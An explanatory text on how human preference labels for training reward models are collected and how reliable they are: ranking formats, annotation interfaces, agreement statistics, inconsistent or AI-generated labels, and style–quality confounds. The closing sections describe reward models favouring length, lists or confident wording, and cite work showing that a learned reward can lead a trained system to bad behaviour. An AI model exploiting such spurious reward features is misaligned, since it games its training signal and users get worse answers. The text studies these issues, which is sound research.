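Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent judgments. If an annotator ranks the oven answers A, C, B, D, the three neighbouring pairs (A over C, C over B, B over D) determine the other three. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6 bits for six independent choices. For nine answers, the figures are 18.5 and 36 bits.

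An annotator who misreads one of nine answers and ranks it in the wrong place can get up to eight of the 36 pairs wrong. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator whose separate choices would form a cycle has to settle on a single order, so the data doesn't show the inconsistency.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model, they at first shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated. Each of the nine answers appeared in eight different pairs, so the network could adjust to the same text eight times in one pass through the data. It overfitted after that single pass, learning particular answers and predicting new choices less well.

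Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The network makes one combined adjustment for the whole ranking, and a prompt with 36 pairs doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with six. The method also saves computing, because the network processes each of the nine answers once instead of processing 72 answers in 36 separate pairs. Each training step covered 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs. The reward model stopped overfitting and predicted new choices much better.

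The averaging corrects the weight of each ranking but can't add information. InstructGPT's comparison data are better described as about 33,000 rankings than as several hundred thousand pairs. Anyone who splits such data into training and test sets should do so by prompt, because otherwise the same answer can appear in both and make the reward model look more accurate than it is. The same applies to datasets in which people pick one answer out of four, because all three resulting pairs share the chosen answer.

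### Writing before judging

A good summary has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the original, but an annotator who reads the post first can easily fill in whatever the summary leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had annotators read the summaries first and write down what each seemed to say, which they called a "naive interpretation". The annotators then read the post and compared the summaries. In the wedding example, a reader who saw only the second summary could not have guessed that the post involved buying a dress. The researchers found that this step exposed ambiguities that annotators might have missed after reading the post.

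OpenAI's contractors now do something similar with requests. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes the work from leaked guides and other internal material seen by the news site 404 Media. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors, who pick a task from a dashboard and work through three stages:

1. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, which may be a whole conversation.
2. They summarise what they think the user is asking for.
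3. They rate and critique several answers generated by ChatGPT.

Writing the summary makes the contractor interpret the request before the answers can influence that interpretation. The summary also records the interpretation, so a reviewer can tell whether two contractors disagreed about the answers or understood the request differently. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that their annotators might misjudge what the customer wanted because they hadn't written the prompts themselves. They told annotators to skip requests that were very unclear.

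Some Project Lily tasks show a "user memories summary" above the prompt, with details such as what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The summary may help a contractor judge which answer would suit that person, but it also reveals more about them. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters personal details out of the conversations, though it acknowledges that some get through. If developers later train a reward model on these ratings without the summaries, the model will have to predict judgments based partly on information missing from its input.

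According to one guide, a good answer should also be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rating under that guide is meant to reflect both style and accuracy, but a single overall rating doesn't show how much each contributed.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, annotators see notes retrieved by the search system and an analysis of the user's intent written by the model they are judging. They can check facts against the notes instead of relying on intuition. The analysis is riskier because, if the model has misunderstood the question, annotators who accept its interpretation may reward an answer that repeats the mistake.

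### Reasons and edits

Annotators' written reasons can help researchers decide whether a surprising label is a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators space to explain their decisions, which proved useful when they rated the first three sentences of news articles above human-written summaries, a choice that might otherwise have looked careless. The researchers checked a sample of 143 cases, including 20 in which the opening sentences had won by three points or more, and found that the annotators' explanations for those 20 made sense. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because they were written for someone who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

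In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, several people judge each pair and each must give reasons, so users of the dataset can see whether people who chose the same answer did so for the same reason. But writing reasons slows the work down, and some contractors have used AI for writing that was supposed to be their own.

Annotators can also correct the answer they chose. This adds a second preference pair, with the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected. If the annotator in the oven example picked B and then corrected the multiplier and the temperature, the two versions of B would differ only in the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues note that edits show exactly where two texts differ and that people often prefer the edited version, but that this works only when the texts are similar.

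Editing an answer takes more skill than choosing between two, because the annotator has to know the right answer. Developers also have to assume that the edit is an improvement, unless they arrange for someone to compare it with the original. An annotator who replaced 191 with another wrong temperature would create a useless label that marks one wrong answer as clearly better than another.

### When the chosen answer continues the chat

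Anthropic's early research interface was a chat window where crowdworkers talked with the model. The model offered two possible answers at the bottom of the conversation, and the crowdworker picked the more helpful one. In this kind of interface, the chosen answer normally becomes part of the chat, and the person replies to it. By Meta's count, Anthropic's public data contain 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness, from conversations that average about three turns.

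Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts, and their conversations averaged 3.9 turns. People who write their own prompts don't have to guess what a stranger meant, but they may ask for things that are easy to think up or judge. Contractors who read real users' prompts see the requests that people actually make.

Each choice also affects the rest of the conversation, because the chosen answer stays in it. Suppose the annotator picks the answer with the wrong temperature, 191 °C, and then asks how long to bake a cake. One of the next two answers may give a baking time for 191 °C, and the other may correct the temperature. An annotator who still hasn't noticed the error might see the correction as an irritating digression and reject that answer, adding a second bad label that depends on the first.

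If annotators always continue a conversation from the better answer, the data will contain few conversations that went badly. A model trained on the data will then have few examples of what to do after a poor answer, although its users will sometimes get one. Developers could continue from the rejected answer in a small share of chats. They can also keep all the comparisons from one conversation together, in either the training set or the test set, because the same person made them and they share most of their text.

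### Experiments that change the interface

Developers have based most of these choices on experience and small trials. Lambert's textbook describes interface design for preference data as "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes affect users. Shi and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tried to improve human labels for language models by going beyond a plain comparison of two texts.

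Their interface, DxHF, uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, keeping the original wording where possible. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, with a keyword on each line. When the annotator moves the mouse over a claim, the interface highlights the matching one. In the oven example, a line would probably connect "350 °F is about 177 °C" in one list to "350 °F is 191 °C" in the other, making the contradiction hard to miss.

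*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how annotators can fold the claims away to read the full text, or reorder them by relevance. The annotator still ends by choosing between two answers. A dataset that keeps only this choice won't show whether the annotator looked at the claims.

Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 people recruited online. Each person judged five pairs with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display, and said how confident they were in each choice. The pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a choice counted as accurate if it matched the original label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain display, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Some participants said it helped them spot subtle differences, while others found the extra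 information distracting when the question was simple.

The improvement amounts to about one more matching choice in every 21 comparisons. "Accurate" means agreeing with an earlier crowdworker, who may have been wrong. The experiment used only ten pairs. The researchers left out short answers, pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge, including recipes, so the result provides little evidence about comparing long answers with short ones. They add that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, because turning a text into a list of claims removes them.

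The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who did not report complete certainty. This fits the idea that breaking up a text helps people who are unsure. But participants rated their confidence after using the interfaces, so the interfaces may have influenced who counted as unsure.

The researchers had earlier run a simulation in which a language model scored 50 pairs and a formula turned the scores into choices:

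P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × (s(A) − s(B)))

The simulation uses the Bradley-Terry model with an extra factor β, which is low for an annotator who chooses almost at random. Comparing claims was more accurate than comparing whole answers when β was low, and the advantage levelled off above a β of about 3. The published formula adds up the scores of all the claims, while a whole answer gets a single score between 0 and 1. Adding scores tends to widen the gap between answers, which makes choices less random at the same β and may account for part of the simulated advantage.

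Experiments outside language models show that an interface can substantially change people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared sequences of behaviour in tasks with a fixed reward, and changes to the interface and to their training systematically shifted their stated preferences. The paper compares preference labels to survey answers, which depend partly on how the question is asked. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for chatbot answers.

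A large project could test this with a small share of its data. An experiment that gave each interface to a separate group would need about 1,600 independent comparisons per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for DxHF. Meta's smallest weekly batch for Llama 2-Chat contained 5,561 comparisons.

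## How reliable the labels are

Agreement between annotators, one annotator's consistency over time, and correctness are separate things, and a good figure for one doesn't guarantee a good figure for the others. For example, an annotator may pick the oven answer with 191 °C both now and a week later, and a colleague may pick it too, even though 191 °C is wrong. The table shows four invented groups of annotators comparing pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair really is better.

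| How the annotators choose | Two people agree | One person repeats a choice | The choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Carefully, with random slips on 17% of pairs | 72% | 72% | 83% |
| By a shared shortcut that works on 60% of pairs | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| In two equal camps with firm, opposite views | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Projects that check their labels usually measure only agreement, and many publish no figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement figures in their methods sections.

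### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It means little without the rate that guessing would produce, which is 50% for a choice between two answers and 25% for a choice among four. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on 72% of two-way choices, kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.44, which researchers usually call moderate.

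Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label, so kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked the quality of 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. On another question in the same study, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, evidently because each of them used both labels often.

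If software shows two answers in random order, annotators choose each side about equally often, so an imbalance between sides rarely distorts agreement scores. Ties distort them more. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. A low kappa may therefore mean that annotators have different thresholds for calling a tie rather than different preferences.

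### What annotators have achieved

Ziegler and colleagues had annotators pick the best of four texts. In the main text, they report agreeing with annotators 38% of the time on cheerful story continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. But in the appendix, they give those two figures as agreement between annotators, and list agreement between a researcher and an annotator as 44% and 38%. The table uses the appendix figures. Its last column gives kappa, calculated from the agreement and chance rates shown.

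| Task | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | Two annotators | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Annotator and researcher | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | Two annotators | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| | Annotator and researcher | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
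| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| General requests, InstructGPT | Two annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |

The number of options explains part of the gap between the early and later percentages. Corrected for chance, the 61% or 62% that researchers in the first study reached on four-way choices is about equal to 74% on two-way choices. The annotators in that study did much worse than the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators closely, and those annotators agreed with each other almost as often as the researchers on that project did.

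Agreement also depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. In the same study, agreement between annotators and researchers was about 65% for the least proficient annotators comparing two high-temperature summaries from one policy, and about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest pairs. Even researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the original disagreements must have been oversights or different readings of the task, although some researchers may also have given way to others during discussion.

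Agreement has not risen much since. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The students who checked Jin and colleagues' Chinese-language dataset agreed nearly 80% of the time. Screening annotators doesn't guarantee higher agreement. A second group of InstructGPT annotators, hired without the screening test that the first group had passed, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

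### From agreement to accuracy

With a few assumptions, an agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better answer, every annotator picks it with the same probability p, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

This gives p = 0.83, so each annotator is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

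p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

If annotators and researchers are each right 83% of the time and err independently, the majority label of three annotators is right 92% of the time and should match a researcher's label on 78% of pairs (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues tested this on shared comparisons and found that a single annotator's label matched the researchers' 72% of the time, while the majority label of three annotators matched it 77% of the time. They still collected only one label for most pairs, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

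The rise to 77% also counts against another explanation of the 72%, that 44% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are toss-ups. Two annotators would then agree on 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72% of pairs. But the majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up, so the majority of three annotators would also agree with the researchers on only 72%. Real data probably contain both slips and toss-ups, but the exact mixture can't be worked out from this test, because the published 77% has no margin of error and similar figures in the paper have margins of two to four points.

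A reward model can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. In the calculation above, a model that always identified the better answer would match a single annotator 83% of the time. Two annotators agree less often than that because both make mistakes. Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate as the best score a reward model could achieve, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* does with its 71.4%, but that would be correct only if every disagreement were over a pair in which neither answer was better.

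### Mistakes that everyone shares

The calculation can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. Strictly, p is the chance of choosing the answer annotators tend to favour, which may not be the better one. Some annotators in the 2019 study judged summaries by looking for copied text. Suppose that everyone, including the researchers, tries to pick the summary with more copied text and succeeds 83% of the time. Two people will still agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three will still agree with a researcher on 78%. If the summary with more copied text is better in only 60% of pairs, single labels will be right 57% of the time and the majority 58%. Adding more annotators could not raise the majority's accuracy above 60%.

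Comparing two groups of people can reveal such a bias if only one group has it. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for cheerful continuations, annotators agreed with each other 38% of the time and with a researcher 44% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time. We would expect that order if both groups wanted the same thing and the annotators made more mistakes. For summaries, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time but with researchers only 38% of the time, which suggests that the two groups applied different standards. This evidence is weak because the figures come from 100 comparisons and have margins of two to five points.

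Large samples don't remove a bias that labelers share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures where people prefer advertisements to appear in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates was about 0.97, where 1 means that the halves match perfectly, so pooled preferences can be very stable even if single labels are noisy. But any mistake the labelers share would appear in both halves, so the figure doesn't measure correctness.

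### Do labels record settled preferences?

So far, the calculations have assumed that annotators are trying to report something definite. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels record no settled preference at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training on human labels assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining the labels recovers what people want.
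2. People often answer questions on which they have no settled view. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. People also form preferences on the spot, and choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate.
3. Many labelling tasks, such as judging whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, resemble these questions.
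4. A settled preference should survive a repeat of the question or a harmless change of wording, so a large change suggests that there was no such preference.
5. Existing datasets contain many large changes, and the changes tilt the results in one direction, so averaging won't remove them.

They conclude that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them.

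Survey research supports the second premise well. The third holds for only some tasks, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question. The fourth gives a useful warning sign but not a complete test, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developers meant something else. The fifth depends on the paper's own data, which are less convincing than its headline figures suggest.

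In the PRISM dataset of conversations, participants scored answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to answers to nearly identical prompts, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But the answers were the same in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and different answers can deserve different scores. In an appendix, they report 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the main text.

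In 44 cases the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the absence of any preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were in the first group. Because they classified only inconsistent scores, the results don't show how common such labels are overall.

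In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. A separate analysis used these ratings to test the effect of wording. It compared three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. On a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings that far apart. Three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher judged the requests in each pair to be equivalent.

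Both datasets also use numerical scores. A person whose idea of an 80 changes from day to day will give inconsistent scores, but may still choose the same answer every time. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* that the same experts agreed more closely on how to rank Chinese paintings when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them.

The claim that inconsistency biases the results depends on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as harm to children, with the spread in random sets of that person's other ratings. People with relatively little spread gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. But Li and colleagues chose requests to range from harmless to very harmful, so a careful annotator should often give different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates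 every request involving children near 100 will look both consistent and strict, which could produce part of the correlation even if consistent raters were no more careful than others.

In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The reported 18.6% reversal rate from removing the most inconsistent annotators appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent half changes about 11% of verdicts. Nearly two thirds of the prompts came from the middle of the harm scale, where small shifts easily change a majority.

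These results are a good reason to measure consistency, though they don't show that most preference labels are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Discarding the less consistent labels is harder to justify, because Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found that even low-confidence labels were worth keeping, and leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement did not help either.

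### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people make the same choice twice. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to personal details the participant had supplied, and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer for 51 pairs (68%).

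| First choice | Same answer preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Participants could also answer "about the same", which they did in 18% of the judgments the study kept. A participant choosing at random the second time would therefore pick the same answer only about 41% of the time. Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially since the researchers selected pairs that differed substantially.

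This supports the argument of Ghafouri and colleagues more directly than their own data do, because it involves choices between answers. But with 75 comparisons the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably wider because only ten people took part. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers took it seriously enough to test their models only on pairs labeled "much better".

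### Noise and real disagreement

Retests can also help separate noise from real disagreement. Suppose answers A and B are each chosen half the time. If every annotator is undecided and picks at random, a person will repeat a choice 50% of the time. If half the annotators choose A nine times out of ten and the other half choose B nine times out of ten, a person will repeat a choice 82% of the time. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree 50% of the time, so a repeat rate well above the agreement rate suggests stable differences between people. The 68% repeat rate in the retest is no higher than the 72% agreement typical of other projects. Much ordinary disagreement may therefore be noise, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

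More labels per pair show how evenly people are split, but not why. Three labels are too few to measure even the split well, because careful annotators who each make mistakes on 17% of pairs will still divide two to one on 42% of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. With 25 labels, the same annotators would almost never come close to an even split. But an even split could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from 25 undecided people, and telling these apart requires asking the same people again or having information about them.

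The strongest evidence of real disagreement comes from experts. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use the same detailed rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when their scores are identical. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's eight factors, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

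Some raters consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. An average of their scores may describe an answer that none of them would recommend. Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them would remove the differences between strict and lenient raters, but not those that come from different views of good care. A study of three people can't show how common such differences are among psychiatrists.

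Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for prompts with several acceptable answers. For a question about when Malaysia became independent, for example, one person may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each prompt, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A dataset that kept only the preferred answer would treat the other accepted answers as failures.

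However, the 79% is not in itself evidence of different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some mention local or cultural considerations that explain why a losing answer was acceptable.

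Differences between groups can be real but small. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, and 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. The content of the requests explained about 27%. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. The traits help somewhat in predicting how groups differ on average but are little help in predicting what one person will choose.

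A standard reward model can't represent whether people are undecided or firmly divided. If the votes split evenly, it gives the two answers the same score in either case. If 70% prefer one answer, it scores that answer higher for everyone, including the 30% who consistently prefer the other.

### Careless labels and labels from AI

Some labels don't reflect any attempt to judge the answers. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media) that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that people used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media, said it removes anyone it confirms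 has used AI to complete a task.

According to internal documents that Cox obtained, other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion, but are not allowed to use AI detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. These signs are more useful for checking written explanations than choices, because a click looks the same whether a person or an AI made the choice.

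Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The reporting contains no information on how common this is. If, for example, one label in ten is a random click and the others are right 83% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 80%. If that tenth instead comes from people who judge the answers equally well but deliberately choose the one they think is worse, it falls to 76%.

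Questions shared between annotators can expose both random clickers and saboteurs. A careful annotator would agree with another careful annotator about 72% of the time, while a random clicker would agree with a careful annotator about 50% of the time and a saboteur about 28%. Twenty shared questions are too few to identify a random clicker with confidence, but a hundred are usually enough. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, so an annotator would need 500 to 1,000 comparisons to reach a hundred shared questions. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously during training, so they could have trained the reward model on some of a poor worker's labels before anyone noticed.

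Agreement is much less useful for catching people who use a chatbot. In two datasets that used GPT-4 as a judge, GPT-4 agreed with individual students about as often as the students agreed with each other, so a contractor who copies a chatbot's choices may look like a good annotator. If several contractors use the same chatbot, they will also agree with each other unusually often, so the project's agreement rate would rise as more of its labels came from AI.

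## How the choice of answers ties style to quality

A reward model trained on accurate labels can still learn to favour a style. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be lists, the labels are consistent with people choosing answers for being correct or for being lists. How well training can separate these two explanations depends on how developers generated and paired the answers.

### Where style ends and quality begins

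Style means features of presentation, such as length, formatting, tone and confidence, that a writer can change without changing the content. Quality is how well an answer serves the purpose that developers told annotators to judge, including whether it is correct. A confound is a feature that varies with the one of interest, so the data cannot show which of them led annotators to choose an answer. For example, formatting is a confound for correctness if answers with lists are correct more often in the dataset than answers in prose.

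Style and quality can overlap, because style is defined by what a writer can change and quality by how well the answer serves its purpose. A practical test is to rewrite an answer so that only one stylistic feature changes. If both versions serve the purpose equally well, a reward model should give them the same score. If the new version serves it better, some preference for the feature is justified, and the model is wrong only if its preference is stronger than the improvement warrants.

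*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats factuality and relevance as causes of quality, and length and formatting as "spurious" features that only accompany it. Sorting features by type simplifies the mathematics, but some features can be causal or spurious depending on the prompt.

A longer answer may be more complete or merely padded. An answer that gives an oven temperature can grow by adding the setting for a fan oven, which a cook may need, or a paragraph on the history of the Fahrenheit scale, which is padding. Both additions make the answer longer, so a reward model that simply penalises length will also penalise completeness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing a preference for length also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

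Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore set a narrower standard, that extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. They gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct one and a padded version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the unpadded correct answer over the wrong one, but it often chose the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, erred in the opposite direction, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

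An accurate hedge is part of an answer's content. If a model is right about a certain kind of question 70% of the time, "probably 177 °C" describes its knowledge better than "177 °C", and removing "probably" changes the claim. If a model opens every reply with "I'm not entirely sure", the hedge is only style, because it gives no information about any particular reply.

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. The proposed ranking suits a single answer whose correctness is known, but judging whether a model hedges the right amount requires many answers.

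Numbering the twelve steps of a recipe helps a cook who keeps looking away from the screen, even if every word stays the same, so the formatting is both style and part of the quality. Numbering the two steps of a temperature conversion helps very little. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas from its prose and counts organisation among the ideas. By that division, putting the steps in a sensible order is content, while the numbers in front of them are presentation. The main risk is that a reward model learns a general preference for lists from recipes and applies it where a list is out of place, such as in a message of condolence.

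In creative writing, style may be most of what people want. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened to remove factual errors, grammatical errors and large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and craft. Four standard reward models predicted the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. Of three models that write out their reasoning first, the best reached 81.8% in English, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%. A developer who removed every preference for style to eliminate bias would also remove the preferences that a reward model for creative writing is meant to learn.

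### Lists that win because their author is usually right

Suppose a dataset pairs answers from two models. Model S writes lists and is correct 80% of the time. Model W writes plain prose and is correct 50% of the time. Annotators ignore format and choose the correct answer, picking at random when both are right or both are wrong.

| Outcome | Share of pairs | How often the list wins |
|---|---|---|
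| Only S is correct | 40% | Always |
| Only W is correct | 10% | Never |
| Both are correct | 40% | Half the time |
| Both are wrong | 10% | Half the time |

The list wins 40% + 20% + 5% = 65% of pairs. A reward model that detects only format will learn to score lists ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points, above prose. A model that detects correctness perfectly will learn no preference for lists, because the list wins half the time when both answers are equally correct.

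Real reward models fall between these extremes. Suppose a reward model always detects whether an answer is a list, but only sometimes classifies its correctness accurately. It adds a certain number of points if the answer looks correct and another number if it is a list. The table shows the point values that best fit an unlimited number of labels.

| Correctness judged rightly | Points for a list | Predicted chance that the list wins if both answers look equally correct |
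|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 58% |
| 80% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 70% | 0.57 | 64% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.62 | 65% |

At 90%, the reward model learns more than half of the full preference for lists. In this dataset, a list is evidence that S wrote the answer, and S is usually right, so using the format improves the model's predictions when correctness is unclear. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. The risk of learning this preference grows as quality becomes harder to detect than style.

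The preference does harm once developers train a model on these scores. W can gain up to 0.62 points per answer by switching to lists, even though it is still wrong half the time.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. On new pairs from S and W, a reward model that uses only format predicts 65% of choices, while a perfect judge of correctness predicts only 75% because half of the choices are coin tosses. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) warns that a learned reward can predict held-out choices nearly perfectly by using features that merely accompany the real cause, yet produce bad behaviour in a system trained to maximise it.

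Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how a correlation between two features of the answers can affect a reward model's accuracy. They used GPT-4's scores for truthfulness and instruction following in UltraFeedback, and calculated each label from a fixed mix of the two. As the correlation between the scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar new pairs, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Both features were aspects of quality, but a reward model would have the same difficulty if one were an aspect of style.

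Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also state that the effects of different features can be separated only if every combination of those features occurs in the data. Their example of a rare combination is completeness and conciseness, since few answers have both. If two features always appear together, no amount of data will show which one people wanted. They reserve the word "confounding" for traits of the labeller. For instance, medical experts may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers.

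### Answers from different models

In the example, the list's share of wins is ½ + ½ × (S's accuracy − W's accuracy). If the two models were equally accurate, the list would win half the time, however different their styles. This kind of confound therefore arises only when two sources of answers differ in both style and quality, as different models often do.

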